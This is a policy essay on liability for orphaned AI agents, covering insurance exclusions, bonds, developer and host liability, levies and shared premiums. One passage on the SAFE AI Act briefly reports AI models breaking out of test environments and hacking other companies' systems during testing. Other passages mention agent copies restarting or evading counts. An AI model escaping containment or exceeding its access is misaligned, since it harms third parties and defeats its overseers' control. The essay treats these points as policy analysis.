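The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone, damages property or, for example, libels a competitor. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for libel and similar injuries "arising out of" generative AI. A companion form removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. The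 broadest form, which the insurance trade site PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints in full, removes all of these kinds of cover from an ordinary general liability policy.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Almost any agent built on a language model fits that description. If the furniture shop's agent libelled a customer, a policy with the exclusion would not pay.

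General liability insurance doesn't normally cover unpaid refunds. A company would claim for those under its errors and omissions policy, which pays for professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has written an AI exclusion for those policies too, and for the ones that protect directors. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". A company with AI exclusions in both its general liability and its errors and omissions policies would have very little insurance for losses caused by its own agent.

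Some AI exclusions may be hard to apply to orphaned agents. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. If the insured company dissolved in March and its agent caused harm in May, a claimant could argue that nobody was using the agent at the time. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, so the argument might succeed if the policy was still in force.

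It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the standard forms. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin thinks some insurers will charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them, partly because customers may refuse policies with large gaps. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank's finding that most policies still do not mention AI. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

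Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that an insurer who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. This argument has some merit, since a bakery with a chatbot still needs cover for customers who slip on its floor. Munich Re sells separate AI policies, as does the start-up Armilla with the Lloyd's insurance market. But these policies are new, and a company that has forgotten its agent is unlikely to buy one for it.

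A law that only required operators to be insured would achieve little, because an operator could comply by buying an ordinary policy that covered nothing its agent did. The law would have to specify the cover, including how long it lasts after the operator stops paying. It would also have to account for insurers refusing to sell that cover. If they refused, the requirement might stop much of the activity it was meant to regulate. In California, transfers of old wells almost stopped when buyers had to find a bond for the full cost of cleanup.

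### How far does the comparison with wells hold?

Bonds work for wells partly because of what a well is. An agent differs on nearly every point that matters to a regulator.

| | Oil or gas well | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The company needs a permit | Anyone can usually deploy one without asking |
| Place | Fixed, so an inspector can visit | Any connected computer, and it may move |
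| Counting | The state can list wells one by one | No general list exists, and one program may run many agents |
| Cost of closure | Roughly known, with some expensive exceptions | Usually small, but unpaid promises can add to it |
| After closure | A good plug normally lasts | Someone can restart the agent from a backup |
| Copying | Impossible | Quick and almost free |

The most serious difference is that an AI agent doesn't need a permit. A regulator can demand a bond for a well because the company can't lawfully drill without permission, and a drilling rig is hard to hide. Xu describes agents that generate a pair of cryptographic keys as their identity, start trading at once and pay for their own computing, with no official or sponsor involved. Most agents today have a human operator, but that operator doesn't need a permit either. A bond requirement would have to rely on someone who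 can refuse the agent something it needs, such as a bank that won't open a payment account for an agent without a bond.

The bond amount is hard to set because agents can be copied. If a company declares 200 agents and runs 2,000, the expected harm over 90 days is $360,000, but the bond was designed to cover only $36,000. The undercount may be honest, because an agent can start helpers and close them a few minutes later. The number of agents is the wrong basis for a bond when it changes by the hour.

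It would be better to base the bond on what the agents can reach. If all the copies share one payment account with a limit of $500 a day, and their credentials expire after 30 days, together they can spend at most

$500 × 30 = $15,000

however many there are. The calculation needs no estimate of how often agents make mistakes, and it gives a maximum instead of an average, so it also deals with the rare large loss. A limit like that would have reduced Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 payment to $500. It doesn't limit the damage an agent can do with words, such as libel or bad medical advice, so insurance would still be necessary for those.

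The regulator should keep part of the bond for months at least, because surviving copies of the agent can stay silent that long and then restart. The 30 days that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues allow would be too short.

Shutting down an agent is easier than plugging a well because it takes no drilling crew and the owner can arrange for it to happen automatically. The harm from an agent also tends to stop as soon as it shuts down, whereas salty water from a leaking well can stay in the ground long after somebody plugs it. A regulator of agents could therefore rely less on money and more on making sure that shutdown happens.

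### Do bonds favour large companies?

A flat $50,000 bond would come to $10 per agent for a bank with 5,000 agents, but the full $50,000 for the furniture shop with its single agent. The shop would probably stop using the agent and have staff answer its email again. Large companies can also borrow more cheaply, and sureties ask them for less collateral. If bonds drove out small operators of AI agents, as they did small oil companies in Texas, a few large companies might run agents for everyone else.

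Hua, Peng and colleagues assume in their simulation that 90 percent of providers will lodge collateral when the amount is negligible, but only 10 percent will when it equals the whole value of the job. They chose those percentages themselves, but it is plausible that fewer providers would agree as the amount rises. They also warn that an underwriter who overestimates risk will burden good providers with unnecessary collateral.

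Their answer is to make the collateral depend on risk. If M is the money at stake and p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, one version of their rule sets the collateral at

M / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.2)))

For a job worth $1,000, a provider with a 5 percent chance of failure would post $182, one with a 15 percent chance $378, and one with a 40 percent chance $881. The amount does not depend on the company's size. This version reduced users' losses by 44 percent, the most of any tested.

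How well a rule of this kind works depends on how accurately p is estimated. In the simulation, an underwriter that failed to recognise any risk charged nothing for its guarantees, covered 82 percent of jobs, and ended $67,483 in debt. Estimating the risk properly also costs money, and an audit that a bank can easily afford may cost a small shop more than its agent saves.

A bond based on spending limits would be fairer to small operators, because checking a limit takes much less work than predicting how an agent will behave. Suppose the furniture shop's agent can pay out no more than $100 a day and its credentials last 30 days. It could spend at most $3,000, and at 2 percent a year a surety would charge $60, though it might not accept a client for so small a fee. A government could reasonably exempt operators below some threshold, as Western Australia does for mines with small liabilities.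 It would have to count all the agents under the same ultimate owner together. Otherwise a company with 200 agents could put each one in a separate subsidiary and post nothing.

The objection is strongest for a small company with a powerful agent, such as two people whose software trades with $5 million of their customers' money. They might not be able to raise a bond in proportion to that risk. But if they can't, their customers bear the risk, probably without knowing how large it is. The company could also lower the agent's daily limit in a few minutes and need a smaller bond the same day, whereas the owner of an old well can do little to make it cheaper to plug.

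## Could developers, hosts or an industry fund pay for orphaned agents?

Suppose the two-person trading company disappears without posting a bond, and its agent then loses $300,000 of a customer's money. The customer bears the whole loss unless the law makes someone else pay. Several other parties may still exist: the developer that trained the agent's AI model, the company that sold the finished agent, the host, and any earlier operator who passed the agent on.

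### Who profited, and who can still stop the agent?

It seems fair to charge a party that profited from the agent. Charging a party that could have prevented the harm, or can still stop it, also makes future harm less likely. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, asks whether companies should bear more responsibility if they are better able to identify and reduce AI's risks. The payer also needs enough money to compensate the victim. The table assumes the developer runs the model on its own servers.

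| Possible payer | Did it profit? | Could it have prevented the harm? | Can it still stop the agent? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, from every request | Partly, by training a safer model | Yes, by refusing requests | The largest can |
| Seller of the agent | Yes, from the sale or subscription | Yes, by building in an automatic shutdown | Often, if it still runs or updates the agent | Many are start-ups that may fail too |
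| Host | Yes, from the monthly fee | Partly, by checking whether its customers still exist | Yes, by suspending the account | Large cloud companies can |
| Earlier operator | Yes, while it used the agent | Partly, by choosing a sound buyer and cancelling old credentials | Rarely | It varies widely |

Developers and hosts earn little from an agent compared with the losses it could cause. Suppose the furniture shop pays $4 a day for its agent, $3 to the developer and $1 to the host. In a year, the developer receives about $1,100 and the host $365. If the agent left $20,000 of losses, paying for them would cost either company far more than it had earned from the shop.

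But a supplier can spread that cost over all its customers. If one agent in 1,000 leaves a $20,000 loss each year, the supplier would have to charge an extra $20 per agent each year. That would add about 2 percent to the developer's price or 5 percent to the host's. Making a supplier liable works much like a levy on its customers, except that the supplier keeps whatever it saves by preventing harm.

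The seller has the strongest responsibility for how the agent behaves when nobody is watching, because it could have made the agent stop after a month without a response from its operator. A victim might already win on that argument under the EU's product liability rules, if the rules cover the damage. But the seller may be a small company that fails before its customers do.

The host is better placed to notice that an operator has gone. But a host that had to pay for everything an orphaned agent did would probably suspend accounts as soon as a customer missed one email, including accounts that other businesses depend on. A narrower rule would make the host pay only for harm done after it ignored a credible complaint, or more than 30 days after its customer appeared on a public register of dissolved companies. The host could avoid most of that cost with a cheap automatic check of the register.

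Former operators matter less for AI agents than for offshore oil and gas, where solvent former owners have paid for much of the decommissioning, because many agents probably only ever have one operator. If an operator sold an agent, the buyer may have changed its model, instructions and credentials. It would be reasonable to hold the seller responsible only for what it set up, just as American offshore rules don't hold former owners responsible for wells that later owners drill.

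Several agents may also contribute to the same harm. The shop's agent might pass a complaint to a courier company's agent, which asks a third company's agent to issue a payment. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that current law assumes one identifiable developer and one operator who authorised the agent. When agents choose one another while running, no person has chosen the combination, and the victim may be unable to show which agent caused the harm.

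Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every handoff, including the instructions, the result and the developer of each agent. This would be particularly useful after an operator disappears, because the surviving companies would still have their copies. She also suggests three ways to divide the cost: let the victim collect the full amount from any one developer, charge each developer according to its share of the fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The last would be simplest for a victim, but that developer could have gone out of business.

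### How open-weight models change the answer

If the model is open-weight, the developer usually earns nothing when somebody runs a downloaded copy. The developer also doesn't receive the requests sent to that copy, so it can't refuse them. It can make the model safer before release, but it can't switch off an orphaned agent afterwards.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that policy proposals too often assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. Slater also notes that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in 2026 asking lawmakers for targeted measures on open-weight models instead of sweeping restrictions.

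The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a model bill for American states that would still make these developers strictly liable. For five years after releasing an AI model, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version of it. This would give the developer a reason to test the model before it becomes impossible to recall. But an agent on a private machine could keep running after the five years, and most orphaned agents will never cause a catastrophe.

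A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies product liability. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. People routinely retrain downloaded models on their own data, so a court could well find such changes foreseeable and leave the developer liable.

Collecting damages from a developer may be harder than winning the case. Chinese labs are the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), which proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. An American court can enforce a judgment much more easily against a developer in California than against one in Beijing. Strict liability might therefore push users towards models whose developers will never pay.

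A host can suspend an agent's account whichever model the agent uses, so there is still a case for placing a duty on hosts. The first bill exempts hosts and all other infrastructure suppliers. This exemption makes some sense for catastrophes, because one clearly responsible developer is easier to insure, but it would be a mistake for everyday orphaned agents. An agent on a private machine has no host either, so an industry fund may be the only remaining source of money.

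### What the SAFE AI Act would do

In November 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

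The bill is a discussion draft with no legal force, and its sponsors are still asking for comments. Only one of the three sponsors is a Republican. Hashim and colleagues report an 18-month delay before most of the bill's measures would apply, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would not apply until about the end of 2028.

Orphaned agents were not the sponsors' main concern. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". According to *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done this during testing that summer, and it was legally unclear who was liable. In those cases the developer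 was also the operator and was still around to be sued.

Whether a developer would have to pay for harm caused by an orphaned agent would depend largely on the word "unintended". Nobody intends the furniture shop's agent to libel a customer, but if it promises a refund that the shop can no longer pay, it is doing what its operator set it up to do. The developer could then argue that the model worked as intended and that the harm came from the shop's closure. A law meant to cover orphaned agents would have to either drop the word or treat an agent's actions as unintended once it has no operator.

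The main argument for developer liability is that it gives victims a solvent defendant and gives that defendant a reason to prevent harm. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues for strict liability for the creators of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in its strict-liability model bill that victims should have a remedy without proving negligence, and that the parties whose activity creates the risk should bear the cost. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the incentives and monitoring that help people control human agents may not work on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. If an operator can't supervise an agent well, it makes sense to put more pressure on the company that designed the model.

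Opponents of developer liability say it makes developers pay for harm they did not cause and could not control. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* makes this argument against the bill that became New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on advanced AI, and compares the bill to blaming a carmaker whenever a criminal misuses a car. The comparison works for open-weight models, but it is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer handles each request and can refuse the next one. But the developer may not know that the operator has gone, so a duty to act on reliable notice would be fairer than liability from the first day.

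Congress could also pass Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems and let both victims and federal and state attorneys general sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Suits by attorneys general would help when an orphaned agent costs thousands of people $50 each, since few of them would hire a lawyer.

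The RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish how their models work and fail. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that doctors and lawyers who use the models would remain liable to their own patients and clients. This approach relies on a professional checking the output, and an orphaned agent has nobody to do that.

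California's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks lost its developer liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

### What would a levy cost?

An industry fund avoids having to prove which supplier was at fault. Suppose one million agents are on a register, 2 percent of them lose their operators each year, and closing each orphan costs $300. The fund has to close 20,000 agents a year, which costs $6 million. The levy is

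2% × $300 = $6 per agent per year

In this invented case, the cost rises quickly if the fund also compensates victims. If one orphan in 20 leaves a $20,000 loss, the fund needs another $20 million, and the levy rises to $26. If as many unregistered agents as registered ones are orphaned and the fund deals with those too, the levy on registered operators doubles to $52.

Charging per agent also gives operators a reason to undercount. Hosts and model providers could instead add a surcharge to their bills. If the average agent uses $1,000 of computing a year, a surcharge of 0.6 percent would raise the same $6 million, and a company that secretly ran ten copies of an agent would pay for all ten. The surcharge would miss agents on private machines, but the money would come through a few hundred companies instead of a million operators.

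A flat levy makes careful operators pay for careless ones. Suppose 900,000 of the agents belong to careful operators, who orphan 0.5 percent of them each year, and 100,000 belong to careless operators, who orphan 15.5 percent. Together they still orphan 20,000 agents a year.

| Operators | Orphans a year | Flat levy per agent | Levy based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (900,000 agents) | 4,500 | $6 | $1.50 |
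| Careless (100,000 agents) | 15,500 | $6 | $46.50 |

Under the flat levy, careful operators pay about $4 million a year towards closing other people's agents. With rates based on risk, a careless operator saves $45 a year per agent by becoming careful. If the operators of half the carelessly run agents did so, the number of orphans would fall to 12,500 and the cost to $3.75 million.

The fund would have to base its rates on things it can check, because it can't observe carelessness. These could include how soon an agent's credentials expire and whether a second person can switch the agent off. Operators also couldn't get a discount just by promising to be careful.

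Even with a risk-based rate, operators gain nothing by shutting an agent down properly when they stop running it. A refundable deposit would give them a reason to do so. If operators also paid a $50 deposit per agent and lost it by disappearing, those who abandoned the 20,000 orphaned agents would forfeit $1 million a year, and the average levy could fall from $6 to $5.

### Paying only after an accident

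A levy of a few dollars can't raise enough to cover a $10 billion disaster. The American nuclear industry has an arrangement for such rare, very large losses. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. In 1975, Congress required reactor owners to share one another's losses.

The owner of a large reactor now has to buy about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner pays a retrospective premium, a charge due only after a loss. The premium is the same for each reactor, even if its owner has a perfect safety record, and can reach about $158 million plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. To avoid bankrupting owners, the law limits payments to about $25 million per reactor per year.

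With about 95 reactors, the shared premiums could raise roughly $15 billion. After a $2 billion accident, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the other $1.5 billion, or about $16 million per reactor.

The arrangement lets companies keep their money until it is needed, which avoids the oil industry's complaint that bonds lock up capital. It also gives each owner a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the nuclear industry set up an institute whose staff inspect its members' plants, but fear of stricter regulation and public hostility probably influenced that decision more than the premiums did.

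Nobody has tested whether the owners would pay, because insurers covered the roughly $71 million in claims from Three Mile Island and no accident since has triggered the shared premiums. The act also limits the industry's total liability, and Congress decides how to handle claims above that limit. Victims or taxpayers could therefore bear most of the cost of an accident on the scale of Fukushima, where compensation has far exceeded $15 billion.

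Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposed in 2024 that AI developers should have limited but strict liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance, on the nuclear model. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) comes closer to the retrospective premiums. It proposes that leading developers jointly cover catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. If a developer with $5 billion caused $15 billion of harm, nine others would share the remaining $10 billion, at about $1.1 billion each.

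This could work for a small group of rich developers that watch one another closely. But reactor owners need a licence, can't move their plants, and usually have customers who must keep buying electricity, whereas an AI developer may depend on investors who could withdraw after a disaster. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the remaining developers might have trouble raising money just when they owed it.

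Retrospective premiums would suit ordinary operators much less well than developers. If an orphaned agent caused a $50 million loss, a million operators would owe $50 each. Sending and chasing a million bills would be expensive, and some operators would have vanished by then. If a fifth never paid, the rest would owe $62.50 each. It is better to collect a small amount from operators in advance and use retrospective premiums only for developers.

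### Leaving the loss where it falls

If lawmakers do nothing, victims bear the losses. In the levy example, 1,000 victims would lose $20,000 each, which operators could cover by paying $20 per agent. Most people would find it easier to lose $20 than to face a small risk of losing $20,000. Victims usually could not have prevented the harm, whereas the operator could have set an expiry date.

A fund may still not be worth setting up while losses are small. If only one orphan in 1,000 did any harm and the average loss was $2,000, the 20,000 orphans would cost victims $40,000 a year, less than the salary of one person to run the fund. Nobody has measured how often orphaned agents cause losses, so a government could reasonably start by requiring hosts to report the agents they shut down and any complaints about them. It could set the levy once it had a year or two of figures.

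That approach is riskier for disasters, because a single one could do more damage than all the small losses combined. The government would then face pressure to compensate victims or rescue the companies involved. Trout calls this problem "charity hazard", in which companies that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent the disaster. Taxpayers can therefore end up insuring the industry without charging it a premium.
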